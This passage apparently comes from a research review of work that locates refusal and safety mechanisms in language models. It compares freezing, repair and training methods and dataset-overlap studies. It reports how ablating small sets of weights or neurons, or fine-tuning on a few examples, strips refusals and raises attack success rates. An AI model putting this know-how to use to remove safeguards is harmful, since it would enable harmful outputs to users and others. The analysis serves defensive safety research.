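Some of the other models fit the conclusion better. In GLM-4.1V, removing five text directions lowered refusal by 48 points, and removing fifty lowered it by 52. In Qwen3-VL-2B, the image effect grew from 7 points with five directions to 42 with fifty. But without a random comparison for these models, it isn't clear how much of the growth is related to safety. Li, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish safety-specific directions from the large number of directions that images occupy in general.

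### Diffuse safety or a limited search

Li, Zhang and colleagues call image safety "diffuse", meaning that it is present but not concentrated in a few single neurons. Their best example is Gemma-4-31B, which refused most of the image prompts even though no neuron passed the test. That result would be expected if hundreds of neurons each contributed a little.

But the image search seems to miss neurons that affect refusal of harmful images. Together, the text neurons lowered this refusal by 20 points on average. A search able to detect such neurons should have found many of them, unless they matter only for the new images. Their individual effects on image prompts may have been too small to pass, particularly since the false-discovery correction sets a higher threshold when few neurons pass. Testing groups of neurons on image prompts would show whether this is the reason.

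Other evidence suggests that text and image safety partly share a mechanism. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) used refusal directions computed from text alone to strengthen refusal of harmful images. At first this also made models refuse harmless images, because almost any image moved the activations toward refusal. Subtracting the average activation for plain, randomly colored images largely corrected this, and the text directions then separated harmful from harmless images much better.

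Image safety could also depend on parts of the models that Li, Zhang and colleagues did not test. They intervened only in the language model, not in the image encoder or the layers that connect the two. They also did not examine how attention carries information from image tokens to the rest of the prompt. Zhang, Feng and colleagues found that this attention contributes to the effect of a blank image. In Qwen3-VL-8B, adding a blank image to 100 harmless requests raised the number refused from 46 to 82, and preventing later tokens from attending to the image lowered it to 55.

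## Protecting safety by freezing, retraining or spreading it

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusal even when the data are harmless. If refusal depends on a known region of the model, protecting that region during fine-tuning should preserve refusal. Researchers can also use this protection to test the region without the damage that ablation causes. They have frozen safety regions during fine-tuning, repaired them afterwards and trained them separately from the rest of the model, with conflicting results.

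### Freezing two-thirds of Llama 2

Freezing a weight means leaving it unchanged while training adjusts the others. Wei and colleagues froze the Llama-2-7B-Chat weights that ranked highest for safety, then fine-tuned the rest on 10, 50 or 100 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) in normal use, which was zero before fine-tuning.

| Weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
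|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 10% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 29% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing made a large difference only when the fine-tuning used ten examples. With 50 examples, freezing 48 percent of the weights had no effect, although removing less than 3 percent of them had been enough to stop the model from refusing.

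Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the frozen weights. Suppose a frozen neuron raises the score of "Sorry" to 2, while "Sure" has a score of 1. Fine-tuning can strengthen a different neuron until "Sure" scores 4. The model then complies, even though the frozen neuron contributes as much to "Sorry" as before. Because freezing fixes only the neuron's own weights, fine-tuning can also change an earlier layer so that the neuron no longer receives the input that activates it.

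Refusal can depend on a region and still break when something else changes, so the failure doesn't show that Wei and colleagues picked the wrong weights. The partial protection against ten examples isn't clear evidence for their ranking either, because they didn't try freezing random weights. That might also have given some protection, since a model with two-thirds of its weights frozen has less room to change in any direction.

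### Freezing whole neurons

Li and Kim reached the opposite conclusion with whole neurons and channels. They score each unit by how much its activation varies over a dataset and how strongly it writes to the next layer:

importance = (variance of the activation) × (norm of the outgoing weights)²

A unit with a constant activation scores zero, however large the activation, because it carries no information about the prompt. Li and Kim's safety units are the 1.3 percent of units in Llama-2-7B-Chat whose removal had weakened refusals. They called another 70.6 percent complex, meaning they serve both safety and utility.

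They fine-tuned the model on all 52,000 Alpaca examples or on Dolly, another public collection of instructions. They froze either the safety units and the top complex units, about 7.5 percent of the model, or the safety units and all the complex units, about 72 percent. After training on Alpaca with nothing frozen, the share of the model's answers to harmful requests that GPT-4 gave its worst rating rose from 0.3 percent to 16.1 percent. With 7.5 percent of the units frozen, it rose to 7.2 percent, and with 72 percent frozen, to 4.5 percent.

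Freezing the smaller set (7.5 percent) didn't provide all the protection by itself, because Li and Kim first trained the model for one epoch (one pass through the data) with the larger set frozen. They also doubled the number of epochs when freezing units, so that the model learned the new task at least as well as it did with nothing frozen. This makes the comparison fairer, since a model that learns less would also lose less of its safety.

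Li and Kim explain the protection by arguing that ordinary fine-tuning repurposes safety units for other functions. After training on Dolly, about 65 percent of these units no longer met the criteria for safety units, and most had become complex units. But the classification depends on a cutoff, so a unit just above it could leave the group after a very small change.

Li and Kim compared their method with three kinds of fine-tuning that leave every original weight unchanged and train a small number of added ones. One is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds the product of two small matrices to each large matrix it adapts. With these methods, 25 to 26 percent of answers received the worst rating after training on Alpaca, more than with full fine-tuning. Li and Kim infer that their method's success comes from choosing the right units, not just from leaving much of the model unchanged. They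 didn't compare it with freezing random units.

The comparison doesn't establish this, because added weights can alter the output of any layer, while freezing random units would leave those units unchanged. Li and Kim also took the three Alpaca figures from an earlier study. The comparison does show that refusals can weaken even when every original weight, including those in any safety region, stays the same. This supports the idea that fine-tuning can bypass a region without changing it.

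The paper's 2026 conference version keeps the conclusion that freezing certain components preserves safety, but Li and Kim left the 7.5 percent figure out of its abstract.

### Training only the least sensitive weights

Safety Preserving Adaptation (SPA), from Qi, Wu and colleagues, freezes much more of the model. It ranks weights by Expected Safety Impact (ESI), the score based on a safety judge, and trains only the lowest-ranked 10 percent. The researchers fine-tuned three chat models for 1,000 steps each on news classification, medical questions or math word problems. As a control, they trained a random 10 percent of the weights.

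The attack success rate on HarmBench rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points with SPA and by 8.8 to 11.4 points with random selection. On WildJailbreak, where requests are disguised, it rose by 1.7 to 2.0 points with SPA and by 15.3 to 17.8 points with random selection. The abstract's claim that SPA limits the loss of safety to "within 1%" therefore roughly fits HarmBench but not WildJailbreak. SPA also did slightly better than random selection on the new task in all nine comparisons, so it didn't preserve safety by preventing the model from learning.

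This is the best evidence from the freezing studies that the choice of weights matters. SPA found weights that can change without much effect on safety, but this doesn't show that safety has a particular location. The approximation behind ESI treats a change in safety as the sum of each weight's movement multiplied by its gradient. If training moves only weights with gradients close to zero, the sum stays small, even if refusal depends on all the other weights together.

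### Safety layers and safety-specific neurons

*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* works with whole layers. It tracks how a model's internal vectors change from layer to layer and identifies a small group of neighboring layers in the middle of the model as crucial for telling malicious requests from normal ones. It proposes freezing these layers during fine-tuning. This also freezes everything in them that is unrelated to refusal, so even complete success would provide little evidence about individual neurons or weights.

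Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, looked for smaller parts. They switched off one row or column of weights at a time and measured how much the model's internal output changed. They called a row or column a safety neuron if it mattered for every harmful request in a collection. These neurons contain less than 1 percent of the parameters and are mainly in the first several layers, not the middle ones.

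A neuron that the model needs for all text would also pass this test. Zhao and colleagues' protective method, RSN-Tune, therefore separates safety neurons from "foundation" neurons, which support general abilities. This resembles the set difference that Wei and colleagues used. If the two groups don't overlap, later training on a new task should be less likely to disturb the safety neurons.

In the tests by Qi, Wu and colleagues, RSN-Tune barely outperformed random selection. On HarmBench, the attack success rate rose by 7.7 to 9.9 points, only 1.1 to 1.5 points less than with randomly selected weights. However, they describe the method as training safety-related weights and freezing the others. If they did this on the new task's data, they changed the weights that RSN-Tune is meant to protect, so the comparison may not be fair.

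*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024), an expanded version of the study by Chen and colleagues, also reports poor results for the parts of the model selected by Zhao and by Wei. Copying the activations of either selection from a safety-trained model into an earlier one did not effectively restore safety. Ablating or freezing the same parts could still have an effect.

### Why the freezing results conflict

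The next table compares the conditions of the freezing experiments. The last four columns give ASR in percent. Every row except the last uses keyword matching on AdvBench. In the last row, GPT-4o judged answers to HarmBench requests.

| Study | Model | Share frozen | Fine-tuning data | Before | Nothing frozen | Random weights frozen | Selected parts frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 67% of weights | 100 Alpaca examples | 0 | 94 | – | 89 |
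| Li and Kim | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 7.5% of units | All of Alpaca | 0.2 | 5.3 | – | 3.0 |
| Li and Kim | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 72% of units | All of Alpaca | 0.2 | 5.3 | – | 2.1 |
| Li and Kim | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 72% of units | Dolly | 0.2 | 11.9 | – | 2.9 |
| Li and Kim | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 87% of units | Dolly | 1.5 | 61.2 | – | 40.6 |
| Qi, Wu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 90% of weights | 4,000 math problems | 15.0 | – | 26.1 | 15.6 |

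The most striking difference between the two studies is how much damage fine-tuning did when nothing was frozen. In the same model, 100 Alpaca examples raised ASR to 94 percent in one study, while the full Alpaca dataset raised it to only 5.3 percent in the other. The amount of data can't explain this, since the smaller set did more damage, so the training settings or the prompts must have differed considerably.

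Li and Kim say their method is far more robust than the earlier one because it withstood training on all of Alpaca, while the earlier one had failed after 50 examples. But their unprotected model also stayed almost as safe after that training. A fair comparison would apply both methods to the same fine-tuning run.

The studies' results are easier to reconcile if freezing helps mainly against mild damage. Wei and colleagues' largest frozen set prevented 57 percent of the rise in ASR from fine-tuning on ten examples, but only 5 percent of the rise from 100. In Li and Kim's tests on Llama 2, freezing 72 percent of the units prevented 63 percent of the small rise from Alpaca and 77 percent of the rise from Dolly. Dolly did much more damage to Llama 3, and freezing a larger share of that model's units prevented 35 percent of the rise. However, freezing prevented only 26 percent of Llama 3's smaller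 rise from Alpaca, which doesn't fit the pattern. Li and Kim also froze the first 12 layers of Llama 3 to save computation, which complicates the comparison between models.

The SPA experiments are also among the milder cases, since HarmBench ASR rose by only about 10 points even with random selection. Training on news labeling or math problems may do less to teach a model to answer every request than training on Alpaca's general instructions. SPA also left fewer weights free to change than Wei and colleagues did, and chose them for their low effect on safety. It might hold up better on the 100 Alpaca examples where the earlier method failed, but Qi, Wu and colleagues didn't test it on general instructions or on data containing harmful answers.

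### Repairing weights after fine-tuning

*NLSR* (Yi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) repairs safety after fine-tuning instead of restricting the training. It works on the LoRA weights, which hold both the safety training and the customer's later changes.

It starts by building a reference model that is safer than the original. If a weight is W₀ after supervised fine-tuning and Wₐ after preference training, the reference value continues the change in the same direction:

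W(reference) = Wₐ + β × (Wₐ − W₀)

Yi and colleagues set β to 0.9, so a weight that rose from 0.2 to 0.3 during preference training becomes 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.39.

They then use a variant of ActSVD to find the 20 percent of LoRA weights most important for safety in the reference model. For each layer, they compute the cosine between these weights in the reference model and the same weights after the customer's fine-tuning. The cosine is 1 if the two sets of weights point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The lower a layer's cosine, the more likely its safety weights are to be replaced with the reference values. All other weights keep their fine-tuned values.

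To test the repair, Yi and colleagues trained a version of Llama-3-8B for safety, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 movie-review examples, with 5 percent of them replaced by harmful ones. A judge model rated 56.6 percent of the fine-tuned model's answers to harmful requests as unsafe. The table shows the results of repairing weights chosen in different ways.

| Weights repaired | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
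| None | 56.6% |
| Random | 46.1% |
| Highest Wanda scores | 31.4% |
| Highest SNIP scores | 30.1% |
| NLSR's own selection | 20.4% |

Accuracy on the movie reviews stayed at about 95 percent or higher in every case. Repair also lowered the share of unsafe answers from 56 to 36 percent on Qwen2-7B and from 53 to 18 percent on Mistral-7B.

Choosing weights by any of the three scores worked much better than choosing them at random, so the choice of weights matters here as well. Still, random repair achieved 29 percent of NLSR's improvement. Yi and colleagues attribute this to safety weights that the random selection happened to include. It could equally mean that safety information is spread widely enough for many different selections to restore some of it.

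Much of NLSR's benefit also comes from the amplified reference model. In a separate test with news classification, repairing with the original values left 44.4 percent of answers unsafe, compared with 29.9 percent using the amplified ones. For math problems, the figures were 41.5 and 25.1 percent. So besides restoring damaged weights, NLSR adds a stronger push toward safe answers than the original model had, and this extra push could help even if the damage was elsewhere.

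### Training a small set of weights

Qi, Wu and colleagues also used ESI to make unsafe models safer. Their method, Safety Enhancement Tuning (SET), trains only the top 1 percent of weights by ESI and freezes the rest. They trained three base models this way for 100 steps on harmful requests paired with refusals. The table shows ASR on HarmBench, in percent, after training different sets of weights. "Safety neurons" are those selected by Zhao and colleagues' method.

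| Model | Before | Random 1% | Safety neurons, 1% | Top 1% by ESI | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.4 | 61.2 | 29.7 | 7.2 | 6.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 55.1 | 46.2 | 21.8 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2 | 32.7 | 17.0 | 5.2 | 4.0 |

Training the top 1 percent was nearly as effective as training the whole model. The paper's text gives higher figures for SET in what seem to be the same tests, 10.1 percent for Qwen2.5-14B and 9.1 percent for Llama-3-8B. Both are still far below the results for random weights.

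Zhao and colleagues had reported larger gains from tuning the safety neurons they identified. In their own tests, tuning lowered the harmfulness score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 65.5 to 2.0 and that of the Llama-3-8B base model from about 100 to 13.5.

SET's training data consisted only of harmful requests, so a model could fit it by learning to refuse everything. Qi, Wu and colleagues found that math, coding and general knowledge scores stayed close to those of the original models, so the trained models probably didn't refuse everything. But these tests don't include harmless requests that sound dangerous, which are usually the first that an overcautious model wrongly refuses.

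SET's advantage may be mainly speed. Weights with high ESI scores have large gradients on safety, so small changes to them should have a large effect. Training random weights could perhaps teach the model to refuse too, given more than 100 steps or more weights. With 5 percent of the weights trained, random selection still left ASR above 20 percent, compared with about 6 percent for SET.

Li and Kim got good results by training the opposite kind of component. They taught Llama-7B, an older base model, to follow general instructions by fine-tuning only the most redundant 20 percent of its units. Its opening answers then scored 3.5 on a helpfulness test graded by a judge model, compared with 2.8 after full fine-tuning and 1.3 before any fine-tuning. Its accuracy on math problems rose from 9.2 to 13.4 percent, while full fine-tuning lowered it slightly. Full fine-tuning did better on general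 knowledge.

They didn't use these units to teach refusal, so the experiment isn't a direct counterexample to SET. But it shows that a model can learn a new behavior in components that previously seemed to do very little. Successfully training a behavior into part of a model is therefore poor evidence that the part was already responsible for it.

### Spreading refusal over more components

Because the safety regions they found are small, Wei and colleagues instead suggest training models so that these regions are hard to isolate, for example by integrating them more closely with the regions that support ordinary abilities. An attacker who removed the safety regions would then also make the model less useful.

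Huang and colleagues followed a similar approach when they trained models to spread safety over more attention heads. Suppose refusal needs a total score of at least 3. If one head contributes 6, ablating it stops the refusal. If six heads contribute 1 each, the model still refuses after losing any three. Ablating heads in order of importance would show whether training had produced this redundancy, because the attack success rate should rise later and more gradually than it did before training.

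Spreading safety protects against the loss of a few components, but not necessarily against fine-tuning, which can strengthen the tendency to comply until it outweighs all six heads, without changing any of them. Fine-tuning could also weaken all six slightly.

If developers can spread refusal by training a model differently, the location of refusal depends partly on the training method. The few heads or neurons that a study finds in one chat model may reflect how that model was trained, and we may not learn much from them about how language models refuse in general.

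### Protecting safety without locating it

Some defenses preserve or restore refusals without identifying any safety region. Qi, Panda and colleagues found that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. They proposed a fine-tuning loss that keeps the probabilities of those tokens close to their original values, which they said should make safety harder to circumvent. The loss restricts the model's output but lets training change any weight. In Yi and colleagues' test with movie reviews, it lowered the share of unsafe answers from 56.6 to 50.7 percent, a much smaller improvement than NLSR's.

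Other methods add something to the damaged model. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), fine-tuning raised a model's rate of harmful answers from 0 to 96 percent. The researchers had already extracted a simple part of what safety training had taught the model, and they propose reattaching it to repair the model without new training. *HyperSafe* (2026) uses a separate network to generate a safety add-on for each fine-tuned model. On fine-tuned models not used to train the network, the add-ons kept harmful answers at 0 percent on AdvBench and below 0.8 percent on HEx-PHI, another collection of harmful requests.

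These methods make it harder to treat successful protection as proof of where safety behavior is located. An add-on can restore refusals even if the original safety weights are still damaged. Fine-tuning can also remove refusals without damaging those weights.

The random controls for SPA, SET and NLSR show that some selections of weights protect or restore safety better than others. But random weights are again an easy comparison, and beating them doesn't show that the chosen weights are specific to safety. Freezing the most influential weights for ordinary tasks might protect refusals just as well, by limiting how far the whole model can change. Li and Kim had already identified the units needed to test this. They could have frozen the 13.3 percent of units that mainly serve utility, fine-tuned the rest to the same training loss, and compared the rise in ASR with the rise after freezing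 an equal number of safety and complex units.

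## Whether different datasets locate the same parameters

Before researchers can freeze or repair a safety region, they have to identify it, usually with a single set of harmful requests. If a different set would lead to different weights, a developer can't be sure which ones to protect. Li and colleagues tested whether this happens by running existing methods on ten datasets each and comparing the resulting regions. They list three criteria for a safety region (reliability, locality and convergent identifiability) but examined only the last, which requires that different datasets lead to the same region.

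### Ten datasets for each method

The team tested the SNIP and Wanda scores that Wei and colleagues used, the safety neurons of Zhao and colleagues, the LoRA weights that NLSR selects, and the method for finding safety layers. They used models with 7 to 13 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and, for the safety layers, two smaller models from the Gemma and Phi families as well.

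The first of the ten datasets came from the source the original study used. The other nine were random samples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection of questions and answers labeled for the type and severity of harm. Each sample had as many examples as the original dataset, from 128 for SNIP and Wanda to 2,000 for NLSR.

To compare ten regions at once, Li and colleagues calculated their intersection over union (IoU), the number of components found in all ten regions divided by the number found in at least one. They then recalculated the IoU after removing from each region the components that also scored highly on ordinary instructions. The last column of the table converts each IoU into the largest share of a region that all ten could have in common, using a formula explained below.

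| Method | Components | IoU | IoU without utility components | Largest possible shared core, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 | 80–89%, then 64–78% |
| Wanda | Weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 | 92–96%, then 77–85% |
| Safety neurons | Rows and columns | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 | 90–94%, then 62–70% |
| NLSR, Llama and Qwen | LoRA weights | 0.39–0.45 | 0.08–0.09 | 86–89%, then 47–50% |
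| NLSR, Mistral | LoRA weights | 0.01 | 0.001 | 9%, then 1% |

The ranges cover several models and, for SNIP and Wanda, several cutoffs. Overlap was higher when the cutoff included more weights. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the IoU for SNIP rose from 0.29 for the top 1 percent of weights to 0.42 for the top 9 percent.

Li and colleagues describe the overlap as low to moderate and conclude that the methods find patterns specific to each dataset. But an IoU of 0.29 is far above chance, because ten random selections of 1 percent of a model's weights would almost certainly have no weight in common, which would make their IoU zero.

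Much of Wanda's ranking doesn't depend on which harmful requests are used. The weight sizes in its score are the same for every dataset, and a few inputs are very large on almost any text. SNIP uses a gradient that can change separately for every weight, so the data has more influence on its ranking. Wanda's higher overlap therefore doesn't make it the better method.

NLSR requires a new round of safety training for each dataset, so the regions can also differ because the training turned out differently. Swapping two columns of one of LoRA's two small matrices and the matching rows of the other doesn't change their product or the model's behavior. If the training runs started from different random values, two of them could therefore learn much the same change and still show little overlap. That wouldn't explain why the overlap was so much lower in Mistral than in the other two models.

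### What an IoU of 0.29 can mean

Suppose that a fraction f of each region belongs to a core that all ten share, and that no other component appears in more than one region. If the regions are equally large, then

IoU = f / (f + 10 × (1 − f))

If ten regions of 100 components each share a core of 80 and do not otherwise overlap, together they contain 80 + 10 × 20 = 280 components, and the IoU is 80/280, or 0.29. The SNIP result for the top 1 percent of weights in Llama-2-7B-Chat is therefore compatible with a core that makes up 80 percent of each region. When Li and colleagues removed the utility components, the IoU fell to 0.18, which corresponds to a core of 69 percent.

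These percentages are upper limits. If the components outside the core each appear in several regions, the union is smaller, so a smaller core gives the same IoU. In the extreme case, where each appears in nine of the ten regions, an IoU of 0.29 corresponds to a core of 31 percent.

A single IoU across ten datasets can't distinguish between these cases. The next table gives the IoU that three hypothetical patterns would produce with different numbers of datasets. Each pattern has about 100 selected components per dataset.

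| Pattern | 2 datasets | 5 datasets | 10 datasets | 20 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 fixed components and 20 that no other dataset selects | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| 45 fixed components and a random half of a pool of 110 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 113 components, each with an 88.4 percent chance of selection | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.08 |

Ten-way IoU is lower than pairwise IoU because any one dataset can shrink the intersection by missing a component or enlarge the union by selecting an extra one. In the last pattern, any two datasets select mostly the same components, and each selects 88 percent of the same 113. But the chance that all ten select a given component is only 0.884¹⁰, or 29 percent.

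In the first pattern, the core never changes, but the IoU falls toward zero as datasets are added because each one adds 20 new components to the union. A falling IoU therefore doesn't prove that there is no stable region. It would help to know how many components appear in all ten regions, in nine, in eight and so on.

Even so, the results rule out a region with an exact boundary that any reasonable dataset would reveal. On the most generous reading, a fifth of SNIP's region in Llama-2-7B-Chat depends on the choice of data, as does almost a third of what remains after removing the utility components. The second figure matters more because Wei and colleagues use this set difference to define the region critical for safety.

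Li and colleagues take the fall in IoU after the removal as a sign that safety and utility are entangled. But the IoU could fall even if the safety components were as stable as the others. Suppose again that each region has 80 core components and 20 of its own, and that 40 of the core components rank highly on ordinary instructions. Removing those 40 leaves 40 shared components and 20 separate ones in each region, so the IoU falls from 0.29 to 40 / 240 = 0.17. Part of the agreement between datasets evidently came from components that matter for almost any text.

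### Samples from the same source

Li and colleagues also added the datasets one at a time, using safety neurons in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. When they started with the original dataset, the tenth dataset lowered the IoU without utility components by only 3.3 percent, so the overlap seemed to be stabilizing. But when they added the original dataset last, it lowered the IoU by 23.7 percent.

Both sequences end at 0.19, so the nine samples from PKU-SafeRLHF must have had an IoU of about 0.25 before the original dataset was added. The change of source clearly mattered, but most of the disagreement was already present among random samples from one collection. According to a model that compares the meaning of texts, those nine samples were nearly identical in content.

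Small samples could account for much of this disagreement. A neuron counts as a safety neuron only if it matters for every request, so one unusual request among 200 can exclude it. Li and colleagues kept the size of each dataset fixed, so their results don't show whether larger samples would locate more of the same neurons.

If the components outside the core never appeared in more than one region, an IoU of 0.19 would imply that the core makes up about 70 percent of each region, and adding the tenth dataset would have lowered the IoU by about 8 percent. The IoU fell by only 3.3 percent, so many components outside the core must appear in several regions, and the core is probably well below 70 percent.

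Work on other behaviors suggests that this instability can come from the method as well as the model. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) studied circuits, small sets of connections between heads and MLPs that carry out a task such as making a verb agree with its subject. A common method that scores connections using gradients selected noticeably different circuits from different random samples of the same data. A revised method selected more consistent circuits that reproduced the model's behavior about as well. But sentences built from different templates activated distinct circuits, so better scoring wouldn't remove all the variation.

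### Datasets with a single kind of harm

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues asked whether datasets with more similar content also produced more similar regions. Each dataset covered one type of harm. The experiment used five types for SNIP and Wanda (cybercrime, drugs, threats to national security, human trafficking and violence) and twelve for safety neurons.

For SNIP and Wanda, more similar datasets had more overlapping regions, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.77 between the similarity of two datasets and the IoU of their regions without utility components. But the five datasets make only ten pairs, and each dataset appears in four of them. For SNIP on Llama-2-7B-Chat, correlations this large would arise by chance more than 10 percent of the time. The evidence is stronger for Wanda and for the 13B model.

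For safety neurons, the correlations between content similarity and overlap were only 0.12 to 0.28, so content similarity accounted for at most 8 percent of the variation in overlap. Li and colleagues suggest that this method may depend more on patterns inside the model than on the meaning of the requests. The regions still differed between datasets, and sampling noise is one possible explanation for the variation that content doesn't account for.

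### The safety layers

Li and colleagues could reproduce only half of the safety-layers method. Its first stage is meant to find evidence that such layers exist. At each layer, the researcher records the model's internal vector at the end of each prompt, then compares how similar the vectors are in pairs of ordinary questions and in pairs of one ordinary and one harmful question. In the early layers, both kinds of pair are equally similar. A gap opens in the middle layers and later levels off. Li and colleagues found this pattern in all four models they tested, at about the same depth with every dataset.

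The second stage tries to find exactly where the safety layers begin and end. The researcher scales the weights in a range of layers up or down and counts how often the model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. If the range contains only safety layers, scaling up their weights should make the model refuse more. Extending the range into other layers should dilute the effect, so refusals should peak when the range ends at the boundary.

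The code for counting refusals wasn't available, so Li and colleagues tried counting them with keyword matching and with GPT-4. Neither method reproduced the published number of refusals for the unmodified Llama 2 model, and neither confirmed the boundary in Phi-3. A person then labeled 100 answers from each model. GPT-4's judgments matched these labels more closely than keyword matching did, so an unreliable judge is unlikely to fully explain the failures.

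The team used GPT-4 to repeat the search on two new sets of harmless but dangerous-sounding questions. In Llama 2, the number of refusals had several peaks instead of one, and the peaks fell at different layers for different datasets. In Gemma, the curve for the original dataset was too smooth to mark a boundary.

The first stage finds where harmful and ordinary questions start to look different inside the model. This is weaker evidence for safety layers than it may appear, because the two kinds of question also differ in topic and vocabulary. Comparing two harmless topics in the same way would test whether the difference is related to safety.

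### Neurons that stayed mostly the same

Other researchers have reported much more stable results. Chen and colleagues found over 95 percent overlap when they repeated their training with new random seeds, and Liu, Li and Wu selected 47 of the same 50 neurons from two halves of their prompts. Neither test changed the source of the harmful requests.

Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *NeST*, compared the neurons selected using harmful prompts from two different public datasets. For each of ten chat models, they trained a simple classifier in every layer to separate harmful from harmless prompts by neuron activity, then kept the neurons to which the classifier gave unusually large positive weights. The neurons selected with the two datasets overlapped by 90.2 percent on average, and by at least 83 percent in every model.

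This figure isn't directly comparable with those of Li and colleagues, because it measures overlap between two sets and theirs measure overlap among ten. A pairwise IoU of 0.90 would become a ten-way IoU of about 0.58 if each dataset missed components at random, or 0.64 if the sets all shared a fixed core and had no other overlap. Li and colleagues found similar values for Wanda and for the safety neurons of Zhao and colleagues before removing the utility components. The results of the two studies are therefore closer than the figures of 90 percent and 0.6 suggest.

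Two features of the design also favored a high overlap. Behrouzi and colleagues used the same harmless prompts both times, so half of the comparison stayed the same. They also kept the classifier's settings fixed, although changing the random seed alone lowered the overlap to 76.8 percent on average and to 63.3 percent in Qwen2.5-7B. They attribute this drop mainly to neurons near the cutoff or with redundant roles. Changing the dataset and the seed together would probably have lowered the overlap further.

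Their neurons also only had to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts, which may be a more stable property than mattering for a refusal.

### Different components with the same effect

Li and colleagues compared the components identified with different datasets, but they didn't ablate the regions from each dataset to see whether removing each one stops refusals. They leave the link between overlap and actual safety to future work. They stress that their results concern the consistency of the methods and don't negate the methods' demonstrated effectiveness in particular settings.

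Chen and colleagues compared the effects of neurons selected with different safety datasets, but not how much the sets of neurons overlapped. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports both measures for circuits, separating their overlap from how well each circuit reproduces the model's output.

A direct test for safety regions would be to split the regions from two datasets into the part they share and the parts unique to each, then ablate each part separately and compare the results with ablating random sets of the same size. If refusals stopped only when the shared part was ablated, the low IoU would mostly reflect noise in which other parameters each dataset selects. If ablating either of the unique parts also stopped refusals, refusal could be disrupted in several places.

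Results on a simpler task suggest that the second outcome is a real possibility. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, studied how GPT-2, a small early language model, chooses the right name to complete a sentence. They searched for a set of connections that could do this with everything else switched off. They then searched for another set, with a penalty for reusing connections from the first. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared 96, an IoU of 4.1 percent. Each set completed every test sentence correctly.

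When the team instead switched off one set and kept the rest of the model, including almost all of the other set, accuracy fell to about 46 percent, no better than guessing between two names. Two nearly separate regions can each be enough for a behavior, and removing either can still break it. But the search was designed to find sets with little overlap, so it shows only that such alternatives can exist. Li and colleagues applied the same method to different data without requiring it to avoid sets found earlier.

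Low overlap can also accompany real differences in function. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied research choices, such as prompt wording and ablation type, within a defensible range. The resulting circuits were more alike than random circuits of the same size, but they still differed considerably in function.

A circuit can also overlap heavily with a known one and still fail to reproduce the model's behavior. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) looked for the smallest automatically selected circuit that contained at least 90 percent of the parts of a circuit researchers had found by hand. For the name task, this circuit reproduced none of the model's behavior, and for a task about comparing numbers, it reproduced 51 percent. A few missing parts, or wrong connections between the right parts, can stop a circuit from working.

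### Three explanations

Li and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the lack of agreement. Safety may depend on parts that are spread through the model and vary with the request. A safety region may exist but have no precise boundary. Or other neurons may compensate when researchers freeze a region.

The imprecise boundary fits the results well, since a tiny change in score can move a component across the cutoff. Set difference makes this worse because it removes weights that rank highly for utility, which often include those with the highest safety scores. The remaining weights are more likely to lie near the cutoff, where a different sample can easily change which ones are selected.

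The correlations for SNIP and Wanda somewhat support the idea that the relevant parts of the model vary with the request. So does Liu, Li and Wu's finding that neurons selected with suicide-related prompts only partly overlapped with those selected with harmful prompts in general.

Compensation by other neurons is a poor explanation for the low IoU. Li and colleagues computed the SNIP, Wanda and neuron scores for every dataset on the same model, without freezing or removing any earlier region, so other neurons had no lasting change to compensate for. Compensation might still explain why freezing a region often fails to protect refusals.

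### Safety neurons in different languages

Translating a dataset changes the data but keeps the content the same. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) translated 802 jailbreak requests from English into Chinese, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Afrikaans and Nepali. They selected safety neurons separately for each language in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, defining a neuron as a row or column of an attention matrix. They kept the neurons whose removal most changed the model's output on jailbreak requests, and excluded any that were equally important for ordinary requests in the same language.

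The exclusion removed nearly everything. Between 91 and 95 percent of the top neurons for ordinary requests were also top neurons for jailbreak requests.

The researchers then looked for the neurons that each language shared with English, and found a different set for each language even though the requests were the same. They suggest that English acts as a hub, with separate routes leading to it because languages differ in their grammar and in how the model splits their words into tokens.

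They masked both kinds of neurons and had GPT-4o judge the answers to two multilingual sets of harmful requests. The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over all languages in the first pair of columns and over all languages except English in the second.

| Model | Requests | Intact | Each language's own neurons masked | Intact, without English | Neurons shared with English masked |
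|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | AdvBench-x | 15.6 | 41.5 | 18.1 | 27.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | MultiJail | 19.9 | 52.4 | 22.1 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AdvBench-x | 30.2 | 67.0 | 34.3 | 40.7 |
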